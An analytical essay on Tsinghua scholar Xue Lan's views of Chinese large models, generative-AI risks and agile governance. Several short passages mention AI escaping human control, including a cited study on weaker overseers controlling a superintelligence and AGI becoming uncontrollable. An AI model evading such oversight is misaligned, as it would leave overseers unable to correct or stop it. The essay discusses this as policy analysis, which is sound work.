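# Xue Lan on generative AI and large models after ChatGPT

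## Xue Lan and the state of China's large models after ChatGPT

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. In 2023 and 2024 he spoke often about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request, and about the large models behind it. These are large neural networks that learn from broad data and can perform many tasks. He judged the Chinese industry more harshly than one would expect from its numbers, listed the risks he saw and argued for quick, light regulation. By 2026 he was also discussing the dangers of the most advanced systems with the American senator Bernie Sanders. Whether ChatGPT explains that later concern has to be judged from what he said before and after its release, mostly in speeches and interviews that English readers know in translation.

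According to Tsinghua University, Xue received a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. He held a series of deanships in its School of Public Policy and Management between 2000 and 2018. He is now dean of Schwarzman College and heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He is also a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet.

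An adviser with these posts can suggest ideas to officials and help write texts that they later borrow from, but he cannot issue a binding rule, license a model or fine a company. CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) called the expert committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government", which overstates its power. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reported that its members are AI and public policy experts from universities and research institutions. Government departments make the binding rules, and seven of them issued the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules for public generative AI services. Xue's account of Chinese AI is therefore a well-placed scholar's opinion, not state policy.

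The committee was set up in February 2019 and published eight governance principles on 17 June that year. The database entry AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) classes them as "aspirational", and they contain no penalties. In the English text, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the fifth principle is that people should be able to control, audit and trace AI. The eighth is agile governance, an approach since linked with Xue, which means acting early with incomplete rules, working with companies and revising often. In its last sentence, the committee tells AI developers to "continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The committee had therefore stated an interest in more advanced systems more than three years before ChatGPT. But the sentence names no particular risk and makes nobody responsible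 for the research, and because it comes from a committee, it cannot show how much the subject mattered to Xue himself.

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was a chat interface to a large language model, a large model that learns mainly from text, and it could draft essays, answer questions and write code. OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China, and Chinese companies hurried to build their own. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023, Alibaba presented Tongyi Qianwen (now Qwen) in April, and dozens of start-ups, universities and industrial firms followed. Meanwhile, Meta was releasing its Llama models with open weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Anyone with the weights could run the model and build on it, so newcomers no longer had to start from scratch.

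### The diagnosis of spring 2024

Xue assessed this rush in a keynote at an academic conference on China's digital economy, reported on 1 April 2024 and translated by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He said that China had more than 130 large models and had made significant progress in quantity. He then described the models' problems.

Many of China's large models were made by "wrapping" (套壳, which the translation renders as "encapsulation"), putting a shell around a foreign open model, or by "assembly" (拼装), joining several such models into a bigger one. The results had limited originality. Computing power was another problem. The United States had banned the sale of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China, and Xue described the effect on companies with a colloquial Chinese expression for choking. Data was plentiful but of poor quality. Few suppliers offered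 it in standardised form, according to Xue, because general data services made no profit, holders of public data did not want to clean it, and customised work cost more. Investors were short-sighted, partly because they did not trust China's capital market policies to stay stable and partly because large models were hard to turn into a business.

His last complaint was that innovation in China still moved in a line from academic research to engineering to products, and that research, engineering and the market had never formed a single ecosystem. American companies, by contrast, kept announcing breakthroughs. He cited OpenAI's video generator Sora and a chip from the start-up Groq that he said ran models ten times faster than a graphics processor on a tenth of the energy. The gap in large models between the two countries had widened.

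In the speech, Xue also credited China with the world's largest output of AI papers, an early start on governance and a very broad range of uses for AI. He said one factory of the machinery maker Sany had used AI to raise its efficiency by 185% and cut its production cycle from 30 days to 7. He wanted fair competition between private, state and foreign firms, and more openness to foreign talent, pointing out that OpenAI had drawn its people from many countries.

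Xue named no wrapped model, did not estimate what share of the 130 were wrapped, and did not say how he measured the widening gap. The count of 130 is also uncertain. Three months later, a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported by China Daily (2024), counted 1,328 large language models worldwide and attributed 36% of them, or about 480, to China. China is unlikely to have added 350 models in three months, so the two figures probably rest on different definitions of a model. *人工智能大语言模型技术发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024), a June 2024 study by 中国软件评测中心, a testing centre under the industry ministry, lists computing power and data quality among the things large models depend on, as Xue did.

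### What counts as wrapping

Strictly speaking, wrapping means that a company builds a model on the weights of another developer's open model and presents the result as its own work.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples, so that it follows instructions better or handles legal questions, for example. It becomes wrapping only if the developer hides or denies where the model came from. Training from scratch means starting with random weights and learning everything from data, which takes far more computing power. A developer who trains from scratch can use a published architecture, the blueprint of the network, without wrapping, because it contains no learned knowledge.

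Wrapping is hardest to judge when a company starts from an open model and trains it much further. Suppose a company downloads a model trained mostly on English, trains it on hundreds of billions of words of Chinese, extends its vocabulary and teaches it to hold a conversation. Much of what a Chinese user values in the product may be the company's own work. It is still wrapping if the company announces the model as "self-developed" and doesn't mention the base, however much training it did, but not if the company names the base.

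Some companies openly acknowledge the models they build on. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained several Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own reasoning model and included the base model's name in each product's name.

Xue was using the word more loosely, to criticize limited originality, which comes in degrees and has little to do with honesty. A heavily retrained model could be fairly original and still fail the strict test because its base was undisclosed. An openly labelled copy with a new interface would pass despite contributing nothing. He probably meant that too few Chinese companies were training good base models of their own.

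### How the diagnosis held up

A prominent counterexample appeared within a year. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, both with open weights and both competitive with leading American systems. It had trained V3 itself, with its own changes to the architecture. Chen and Dong (2025), two legal scholars at Nankai University, credit OpenAI with taking the large model "from 0 to 1" and setting the industry's standard, and DeepSeek with then innovating in architecture. By their account, Xue was half right. DeepSeek's financing also fits Xue's account better than it first appears to, because a company with a hedge fund behind it did not need the impatient investors he was complaining about.

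By 2026 the borrowing had reversed. That summer Hugging Face, the American platform where most developers publish and download open models, reported that most American open models above 100 billion parameters (learned weights) released since January were adaptations of Chinese ones. The Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻 accused the Americans of copying China's homework in the headline of its account of the report, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Most of this is probably not wrapping by the strict definition, because converting a model's file doesn't amount to claiming to have invented the model. The adaptations include fine-tuning, but also quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines), conversion between file formats and tuning for particular chips. AMD, for example, uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original base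 model of that size.

Other counts also show wide use of Chinese models, though some are inflated. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen by Hugging Face's count, and more than 300,000 by the Qwen team's count, which Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. On OpenRouter, which sells developers access to many models, Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens (units of text) in one October week and American models processed 18.97 trillion, according to Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) in the state-linked Global Times.

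These are measures of popularity. Cheap models do well on them, and OpenRouter is a single marketplace. On Hugging Face, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the model's size is known, so download share is weak evidence about the frontier. The same data support Xue's scepticism about counting models at all, since 1.5% of the platform's repositories receive 99.2% of the downloads.

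The best figure on quality is how many months models lag behind their rivals. According to Hugging Face's autumn report, as summarised in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), leading open models match the scores that closed models reached two to five months earlier on some benchmarks, at about a tenth of the cost in some uses. Chinese models hold most of the top places among the platform's most popular open models, so this is roughly, but not exactly, a comparison of Chinese and American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months and blames export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Distillation isn't wrapping, because it copies no weights, but it also raises Xue's worry about originality, in a form he did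 not mention.

Even a nine-month gap would be modest, and Xue's view that the gap was widening did not predict well how Chinese models would develop. That view may have been fair in early 2024, just after Sora appeared, but he offered no measurement that would show whether it was.

His point about chips has held up much better. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of the largest AI data centres in China for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, used the heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and combined that with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip Xue had named (90%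 interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The estimate covers only one site and its interval is wide, but even the upper end is only about an eighth of the figure for Colossus 2, and the authors found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China also appears to lag in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total production of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they attribute much of its difficulty in catching up to export controls. A policy change could quickly give China more computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if Washington allowed China to buy three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026,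 they would provide more computing power than China could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

Xue had treated the chip shortage and the lag in models as parts of one problem, but DeepSeek built a strong model, V3, despite the shortage. It trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had altered to satisfy earlier American rules, so V3 did not prove that China could do without Nvidia.

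### The 2025 paper with Jiang

None of this settles the complaints about data, investors and the linear path, but Xue gave his own view a year later. He and Jiang Lidan, a management scholar at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, wrote *Generative AI-driven paradigm shift for future industrial innovation* (Xue and Jiang, 2025) for the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the months after DeepSeek's success. The tone about open models has changed since the keynote, where Xue described them as foreign bases for Chinese shells. He and Jiang describe China's own open models as cheap, efficient and capable, and write that they are spreading generative AI into manufacturing, government and education.

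The authors list familiar things that China still needs: original breakthroughs "from 0 to 1", high-end chips, rules for labelling data, and a national set of tools for checking data quality. The last two suggest that Xue did not think the data problem was solved. As an alternative to the linear path, the authors propose what they call coupling two chains, in which pilot zones in places such as Xiong'an and the Greater Bay Area would test new models in real industries and feed the results back into research. Xue took the argument further in a speech published as Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), in a translation he revised himself. He rejected the idea that better models lead to social benefit on their own, and he described China as still in transition from follower to shaper of technology.

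The paper's most concrete proposal is for companies to publish data from failed experiments, such as the logs of a training run that crashed. A shared library would sort the cases so that others could avoid the same mistakes. Teams whose failures exposed a common technical bottleneck would receive subsidies, computing resources or public credit. The idea is appealing, but a competitor can learn a good deal from a crash log about what a company is building, and the paper does not explain why a leading company would accept that for a subsidy. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, so it is evidence of what Xue thought in 2025, not of how the industry was doing.

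It also lists technical loss of control, caused by AI with too much autonomy, among the new risks of generative AI, and proposes safety evaluation by panels of lawyers, engineers and policy experts, along with a "circuit breaker" for crises. In support, it cites an MIT finding that even ideal oversight would control a superintelligence only 52% of the time, and that the risk of complete loss of control may exceed 90%. The two numbers cannot describe the same event. The first comes from work by Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues on games in which a weaker overseer tries to check a stronger system. It is the success rate in the most favourable game at one assumed gap in skill. It is not a forecast, and the paper relies on it too heavily.

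## The risks he saw in generative AI

Xue's low opinion of many Chinese models gave him no reason to think them harmless, since a wrapped model can mislead a customer or replace a clerk just as an original one can. In April 2023, a year before the keynote, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, which became the Interim Measures. Cai's South China Morning Post article on the draft that month, *AI developers must ‘learn to dance with shackles on’*, reported that Xue saw technical, economic, social and political risks for China. He also said that ChatGPT had made people see AI as the leading technology among the several involved in the fourth industrial revolution.

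Little is recorded of his views from 2023, and the four headings do not show what he would have put under each. His other known statement from that year is a global call that, according to Sixth Tone, he signed in November with the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics, around the time that some Chinese industry leaders began to take AI safety seriously. Because it was a joint text, his signature is poor evidence of which risks he would have put first.

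### From four areas to four levels

Xue's 2024 keynote, in Geopolitechs's translation, gives a much fuller account and ranks the risks by how much they put at stake. Individuals face algorithmic discrimination (such as a hiring system that marks down women because past employers did), intellectual property disputes, misinformation, privacy breaches and forgery. Society faces changes in jobs and industries, greater inequality and the energy used to train large models. Xue ranks risks to national security above these, and risks to the survival of humanity highest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, might threaten that survival if it became uncontrollable.

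The 2023 list divides risks by field and the 2024 list by scale, so they match only roughly. Most technical risks seem to have moved to the individual level. The economic and social areas have merged, which makes sense because Xue now treated changes in employment as a cause of social injustice. Politics is closest to national security. Human survival is the one clear addition, although a newspaper's four-word summary of the 2023 risks could easily have left it out.

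Xue said that people were mostly concerned with the direct effects on individuals, and that the effects on society were larger but would take longer, so the levels are not an order of urgency. He also didn't always use these levels. In June 2024, less than three months after the keynote, he told a conference of public policy scholars that the risks were technological, ethical, social and related to governance, according to Beijing Normal University's *Public Policy Challenges in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This list had no separate category for national security or human survival. He probably still worried about both but chose categories to suit the audience, so small differences between his lists mean little.

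In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue grouped AI's risks into three categories: misuse, loss of control (people no longer being able to direct, correct or stop an AI system) and systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. He said systemic risk was only starting to appear, because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale. His view on this had hardly changed since 2024.

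### False answers, forgery and false advertising

"Misinformation" can cover several problems that Xue mentioned separately. His example of a model's error was that someone who asks ChatGPT for the lyrics of Tsinghua University's anthem may get an invented answer that confuses Tsinghua with Peking University. This kind of error involves no intent to deceive. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and the result may not be true. The anthem's words are probably rare in the training data, but the two universities are neighbours and rivals and must often appear in similar sentences, so a model can easily mix them up.

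Someone who forges a video of a politician, or a relative's voice on the telephone, wants a falsehood, so the model that produces it is working properly. As models improve, they therefore invent fewer lyrics but make better fakes. Xue had good reason to notice this, since he had just told a panel in Beijing how much Sora had shocked him. Bit Wise (2024) published a machine-assisted translation of that discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave*. In it, he credits Sora with a degree of imagination, which he had thought was unique to humans.

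He raised the risk of false advertising in e-commerce. Merchants lied about their products long before generative AI, which mainly makes the lies easier to write and to tailor to each customer. Merchants are also easier to find than anonymous forgers, so ordinary consumer law can do more against them. Xue also mentioned price discrimination, in which a platform uses data about its customers to charge them different prices. Customers can't see what other people pay, but the price they are shown is real, so this isn't misinformation.

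The categories can overlap. If a shop asks a model to describe a kettle, the model wrongly writes that it is made of steel, and the shop publishes the text unread, the model's error becomes a false advertisement, although nobody meant to lie. The draft rules of April 2023 would have made the model's provider responsible for much of this. Under the draft, according to Cai, the content of public services should not contain false information, a standard that no developer of a language model could have fully met.

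Xue's remarks from March 2024 on forgery and other misuse are in tension. He told the panel that open source should be encouraged, and that people intent on evil will find a way whether a model is open or closed. At a forum the same month, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), he said that misusing AI is cheap and preventing misuse is expensive. But if low cost is the problem, it matters whether anyone can download a model for free and remove its safeguards. A determined forger may manage without an open model, but may produce far fewer fakes. This weakens his reply to the worry about misuse but doesn't defeat the case for open source, which rests mostly on its benefits to research.

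### Jobs and inequality

Xue argued briefly in the keynote that AI changes the structure of the labour force and of industry. He said this affects the distribution of income, and that the new distribution widens the digital divide and worsens social injustice.

Asked at a panel in Beijing whether white-collar or blue-collar workers would suffer most in the short term, Xue pointed instead to all industries that acquire, process or pass on information, such as film and television, education, art, medical services, secretarial work and legal assistance. He applied the same reasoning to scientists, using a distinction from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He said AI may replace researchers who solve puzzles within an accepted framework, as in current work on protein structure, but will have more trouble replacing those who discover new problems and challenge the framework.

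When the moderator asked whether this would take five years or ten, Xue gave no date. He said the pace depended on how quickly AI improved and how quickly social systems changed, since these systems strongly protect traditional industries. His 2026 speech on AI in society, translated by Pekingnology, gives an example. Officials at the California Public Utilities Commission had told him and his colleagues that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long-haul routes, but the officials expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions were strongly opposed. In the same speech he said that outside a few sectors there had been much anticipation of AI and little tangible progress. The first step of his argument therefore assumes not only that AI can do the work, but also that employers can and will reorganise work around it.

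Job losses would widen income gaps only if the workers who lose their jobs end up with lower pay or none, the gains go mainly to owners or a small group of skilled people, and taxes and benefits fail to make up the difference. If AI lets beginners do what only experts could do before, the pay gap between them may shrink. Xue seems to have thought that people could influence the outcome, since he said in the July 2026 interview that the wealth AI creates should not go exclusively to the companies behind it.

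The last link, from income to the digital divide, is the weakest. The digital divide is the gap between people who can make good use of digital technology and people who can't. This link holds only if a low income keeps people from the tools or from the skills to use them. But many chatbots are free, and the causation may be reversed, with people earning more because they use AI well. In a 2026 speech, Xue cited the 14th Survey on the Scientific Literacy of Chinese Citizens, which found that people with more education and people in more digitalised occupations tend to know more about AI and view it more positively. Younger people were more engaged with it, while older people knew less about it but remained optimistic. Some of these divides by education, occupation and age would exist even if AI had not yet changed anyone's income. Calling the result unjust also requires a moral premise that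 Xue left unstated, such as that the losers had no fair share in the gains.

Chinese warnings about AI's effect on employment are easier to find than figures. The South China Morning Post reported from the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan, that the director of China's National Data Expert Advisory Committee wanted careful scrutiny of AI that replaces human labour without improving services or the environment. Fudan University's *The Development and Application of AI Technology* lists imbalances in the structure of employment as one of three major challenges from the spread of AI, along with social governance and ethics. Both warnings show that Xue's concern is common among Chinese experts, but neither measures job losses.

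Outside China, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) concludes that disruption of the workforce has moved "from prediction to reality" and is hitting young workers first. This supports the first part of Xue's argument and fits his list of exposed work, since junior office staff do much of the routine information processing. It fits the end of his argument less well. If young Chinese workers are also hit first, the group that the literacy survey found most engaged with AI would lose income despite being on the better side of the digital divide. Combining a survey from China with a finding from elsewhere proves nothing about either place, but it is a reason not to treat low income and poor digital skills as a single problem.

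### Driving to the Moon and back

To show that the energy used in training mattered, Xue said that by one estimate ChatGPT's entire training cycle produced the same emissions as driving to the Moon and back. He gave no source. The figure probably comes from Anthony, Kanding and Selvan's *Carbontracker* (2020), which presents a tool for measuring and predicting the energy use and emissions of training a model. The University of Copenhagen's *Students develop tool to predict the carbon footprint of algorithms* reports their estimate that a single training session for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released two years before ChatGPT, would emit as much carbon dioxide as driving 700,000 kilometres.

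The Moon is on average about 384,000 kilometres away, so a return trip is about 769,000 kilometres. A drive of 700,000 kilometres would fall about 69,000 kilometres short, which is close enough for a speech. At about 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, typical of a new European car at the time, that drive would emit 84 tonnes.

This is very likely too low for GPT-3. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan put the training at 28,000 GPU-days, the work of 1,000 graphics processors running for four weeks. GPT-3 needed roughly 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so each processor would have had to perform about 130 trillion a second. That is about the theoretical maximum of the Nvidia V100 chips that OpenAI used, and chips in real training runs are much slower. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) used OpenAI's own measurements of speed and power and arrived at 1,287 megawatt-hours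 and 552 tonnes, or about six trips to the Moon and back.

| Training run | Source | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Return trips to the Moon at 120 g/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Anthony, Kanding and Selvan | about 84 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 | *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* | 552 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | Stanford HAI | 72,816 | about 790 |

Xue's wording also overstates what the estimate covers. The estimate is for GPT-3, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a later model. The 28,000 GPU-days cover one training run and exclude the research and development before it, so they are not an "entire training cycle".

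The comparison with the Moon makes a small amount sound enormous. Masley, in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, objects to such comparisons and quotes one from the Columbia Climate School, which equates GPT-3's 552 tonnes with the emissions of 112 petrol cars driven for a year. At that rate, Xue's trip to the Moon equals a year's emissions from 17 cars. Masley's objection is fair for GPT-3, because a company trains a model once and then serves everyone with it. Divided among 100 million users, 552 tonnes is 5.5 grams each, which is less than a car emits in 50 metres.

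Xue's larger concern has held up better than his example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, emitted 72,816 tonnes, about 130 times the higher figure for GPT-3. It also estimates that AI data centres have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. At full load, they would use as much electricity in under three minutes as the whole of GPT-3's training did. Much of that capacity is used to run models for users, and Xue's example leaves out this electricity use. Water use is harder to judge. According to the report, the water needed to run OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year may exceed the drinking water needs of 12 million people, but Stanford HAI's own summary gives 1.2 million, so at least one figure is wrong.

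According to the University of Copenhagen, the carbon footprint of the same training run can differ more than sixtyfold between Estonia and Sweden because their electricity comes from such different sources. China burns a lot of coal for power, so training GPT-3 there would probably have emitted more than the 552 tonnes calculated using the average American electricity mix. By 2026 Xue was discussing energy mainly as a question of supply. In his speech on AI in society, he said that the location of data centres increasingly depended on reliable electricity and that some of the largest operators were investing in power generation.

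### National security

Xue called the national security issues "equally worrying" in the keynote. He named two, military applications and the impact on social stability, but gave no examples of either.

In Chinese politics, social stability can mean the absence of riots, but officials also use the term to justify controls on what people may publish. The draft rules of April 2023 covered both senses by excluding false information as well as content intended for subversion or separatism. A forged video of a riot would count as both misinformation and a security risk. Mass unemployment, which Xue had placed at the social level, might also count as a security risk. Of the risks on his list, this is the one governments can most easily abuse, because the term is so broad. An official worried about stability may, for example, object more to an accurate report of a protest than to a chatbot that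 gets an anthem wrong.

Xue did not say whether by military applications he meant autonomous weapons, cyberattacks or intelligence analysis. He came closest to giving an example when he told the Beijing panel that biotechnology also carries a risk of misuse, but he was answering a question about open source and mentioned extremist groups and individuals, not armies.

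## The governance he recommended

On 24 March 2024, about a week before the keynote, Xue explained why governments find AI so hard to deal with, on a panel at the China Development Forum, an annual state-run meeting in Beijing. Geopolitechs lists four difficulties from his remarks. The forum's own Chinese summary, published by the China Development Research Foundation, lists five because it separates out the rivalry between China and the United States. Xue kept all five in a paper that August with Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua, *人工智能发展的前沿趋势、治理挑战与应对策略* (Xue and Wang, 2024).

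### Why AI is hard to govern

Xue's first point was that AI changes while a law goes through rounds of argument and review. He repeated this in Shanghai in July, according to Shine's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024). In June 2026 he told Kaiser Kuo that new frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability) had once come every half year and now sometimes came within weeks, in the Sinica podcast episode *Agile Governance*. This pace does not make every rule obsolete. A rule for models above a certain size may soon cover the wrong ones, but a ban on using a cloned voice for fraud still applies to next year's models.

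Xue then said that companies do not know what worries officials most, while officials do not know what risks the technology carries. Sometimes neither side knows the risks, which he called mutual ignorance. Officials can make a company disclose that its chatbot gives bad medical advice if the company knows this, but disclosure cannot help when nobody knows how a model will behave, so somebody has to do the research.

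*全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft report that Xue's institute prepared with Alibaba, cites a Stanford count in which industry produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and universities produced 15. The count suggests that more of the knowledge is in industry. The report does not necessarily reflect Xue's own opinion, and Alibaba has an interest in how China regulates AI. According to the Institute for AI International Governance of Tsinghua University, Gu Dengchen, a policy researcher at Alibaba, has called it crucial to use industry's role in AI governance.

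The third difficulty Xue named was cost. He said that misusing AI is cheap, and that preventing misuse costs far more than the harm the misuse might do. The second claim also appears in the China Development Research Foundation's Chinese summary, so it probably isn't a translation error, though it reads like one. The summary isn't a transcript, so the wording may not be exactly his.

Taken literally, the claim is an argument against prevention. Suppose a swindler spends 1,000 yuan on cloning voices and cheats a bank's customers out of 100,000 yuan. If the bank could have stopped the fraud with 20,000 yuan of checks, prevention would have cost twenty times what the swindler spent but saved 80,000 yuan on balance. If the checks cost 300,000 yuan and stopped only this fraud, compensating the customers would be cheaper. Xue's argument requires only that prevention cost more than carrying out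 the misuse, as in the first case. The literal claim also cannot apply to threats to humanity's survival, the highest risk on his list, because no prevention budget could exceed that loss.

The August paper puts the point better, describing the costs and benefits of prevention as unequal. In the example, the bank pays for the checks and its customers get the benefit. Unless the bank has to refund customers, it loses 20,000 yuan by running the checks. That is a good argument for making companies liable, which is not an especially light form of regulation.

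The last of the four difficulties is that many institutions overlap and none is in charge. Professional bodies, international organisations, foundations and companies all want a part in governing AI. Xue pointed out that the Chinese government can regulate Chinese companies but not American ones, and he doubted that the United Nations could manage many companies at all. In *人工智能国际治理* (2024), Xue and Zhao Jing, also of Tsinghua, propose bodies that connect the existing ones, rather than a single AI regulator for the world. This could preserve an advantage of overlap, since one institution can act when another is stuck.

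### Agile governance

Agile governance was already among the 2019 principles, and in 2024 Xue recommended it again as a remedy for these difficulties. Two years later he gave Kuo a fuller definition with three elements: a changed mindset, partnership with companies and light tools.

Officials normally try to review all the evidence, consult everyone and leave no gaps. Xue said that by the time they finish, what they are regulating has changed, so they must move fast and give up on being comprehensive and accurate about everything. They must also stop treating companies as opponents in a game of cat and mouse, because each side lacks much of the information it needs and gains little by hiding what it knows from the other.

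In his 2026 speech on AI in society, translated by Pekingnology, Xue mentioned auditing, certification and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) as governance tools. An earlier paper by Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing, *人工智能敏捷治理实践* (2024), recommends that regulators classify risks by industry and choose from a matching toolbox for each class.

Agile governance imposes duties sooner, in a form that officials expect to correct, so it is not deregulation. Sheehan (2024) found in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that in 2021 and 2022 China became the first country to implement detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. An interview by Sandvall, Pomortseva and Kämpe (2026) describes rules on recommendation algorithms, followed by a requirement to label deepfakes in 2022 and rules for chatbots in 2023.

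The sequence also shows how this approach differs from a single comprehensive law such as the European Union's AI Act. Adding one rule per problem is quicker, but it can leave gaps, and a company may have to satisfy several rules that do not fit together. Many Chinese legal scholars wanted one law. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, the editors wrote that support for AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, although scholars still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. Agile governance is compatible with such a law as long as regulators do not wait for it to act.

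In the keynote, Xue asked for governance that was both agile and predictable. These aims are hard to reconcile, because a company planning a three-year investment will not find rules predictable if officials revise them every year. Fixed review dates and long notice periods would help, but they would also slow changes to the rules.

China's tools may not be so light in practice. *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* (Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang, 2025) analysed Chinese plans, laws, standards and statements of principle from 2017 to 2024 and found that hard legal rules dominated and soft constraints were lacking. An analysis of texts cannot show how strictly officials enforce the rules, but it suggests that the third element is more Xue's advice to China than a description of what China does.

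### The Interim Measures

The 2023 rules for generative AI are the best test of the idea because the government published both a draft and a final text. Jia Yuxuan and Zichen Wang (2023) compared the two on the day the final text appeared, in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
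| Issuer | The internet regulator alone | Seven departments |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public in China gets no service |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All public services, before launch | Only services able to sway public opinion or mobilise society, with no explicit "before launch" |
| Users' real names | Providers must require them | Clause deleted |
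| False information | Content should contain none | Ban on "false and harmful" information that the law prohibits |
| Discrimination | Shorter list of forbidden grounds | Longer list, which includes health |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Must still do so |

The Measures do well on speed. The government had a draft less than five months after ChatGPT's release and a final text three months later, which it called "interim".

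The softening may not have been agile. It looks like a concession to industry, and the timing supports that reading. The day before, Premier Li Qiang had met the leading internet companies to encourage them, and the state planning agency had endorsed some of their projects. Jia Yuxuan and Wang think officials wanted to balance development and security and avoid stifling innovation. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* also describes a tension between development and security in the provisions.

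Relaxing the draft's unattainable standard on false information corrected a mistake, which is the purpose of consultation. Deleting the real-name clause helped both companies and users who value their privacy. Narrowing the duty to undergo a security assessment was closer to a concession to industry. The government conceded nothing on political content, so industry's influence had a clear limit.

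The exemption for research and internal use is the change that matters most for the risks Xue ranked highest. Sina's *Progressive AI regulation* describes the Measures as focused on services and the security of their content, leaving room for model development. That focus makes sense if the danger is what a chatbot tells the public, but the rules would not cover a model that became uncontrollable in a laboratory before anyone offered it as a service.

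If the Measures were agile, one would also expect officials to tighten rules when they saw a need. They did so in 2025 with new rules on labelling AI-generated content, which built on those of 2022. The July text was therefore probably both a correction and a concession. Partnership makes the two hard to tell apart, since a regulator who listens to companies will hear both good objections and self-serving ones.

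Xue has been less forgiving of a similar move in Europe. In *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (Xue, 2026), an October article, he criticised the European Union for postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems to the end of 2027. He called this a retreat under competitive pressure and said that most economies back down when their regulatory ambitions conflict with competitiveness. The Chinese and European moves seem to have had much the same motive, though Xue could point out that China softened a draft, whereas Europe softened a law it had already passed.

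### The critics and the 2021 crackdown

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that China's leniency towards AI companies is strategic. It may give them a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but it also risks a regulatory lag that could lead to accidents and even disasters.

Xue gave his best answer to this in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology. He said that no other country guides AI development as actively as China, and that China quickly brings in laws to address a problem when it emerges. This answers the charge that China does nothing, but not Zhang's charge, because a rule that follows the problem comes too late if the problem is a disaster. Xue himself said in the interview that advance preparation was essential, since a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami".

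Other critics worry about the opposite error. In late 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 brought a wave of antitrust and data cases against internet companies they had long left alone. A critic interviewed by The Wire China describes a cycle of regulators doing too little and then too much. Agencies faced few checks and used the moment to expand their power, and the companies hardly resisted.

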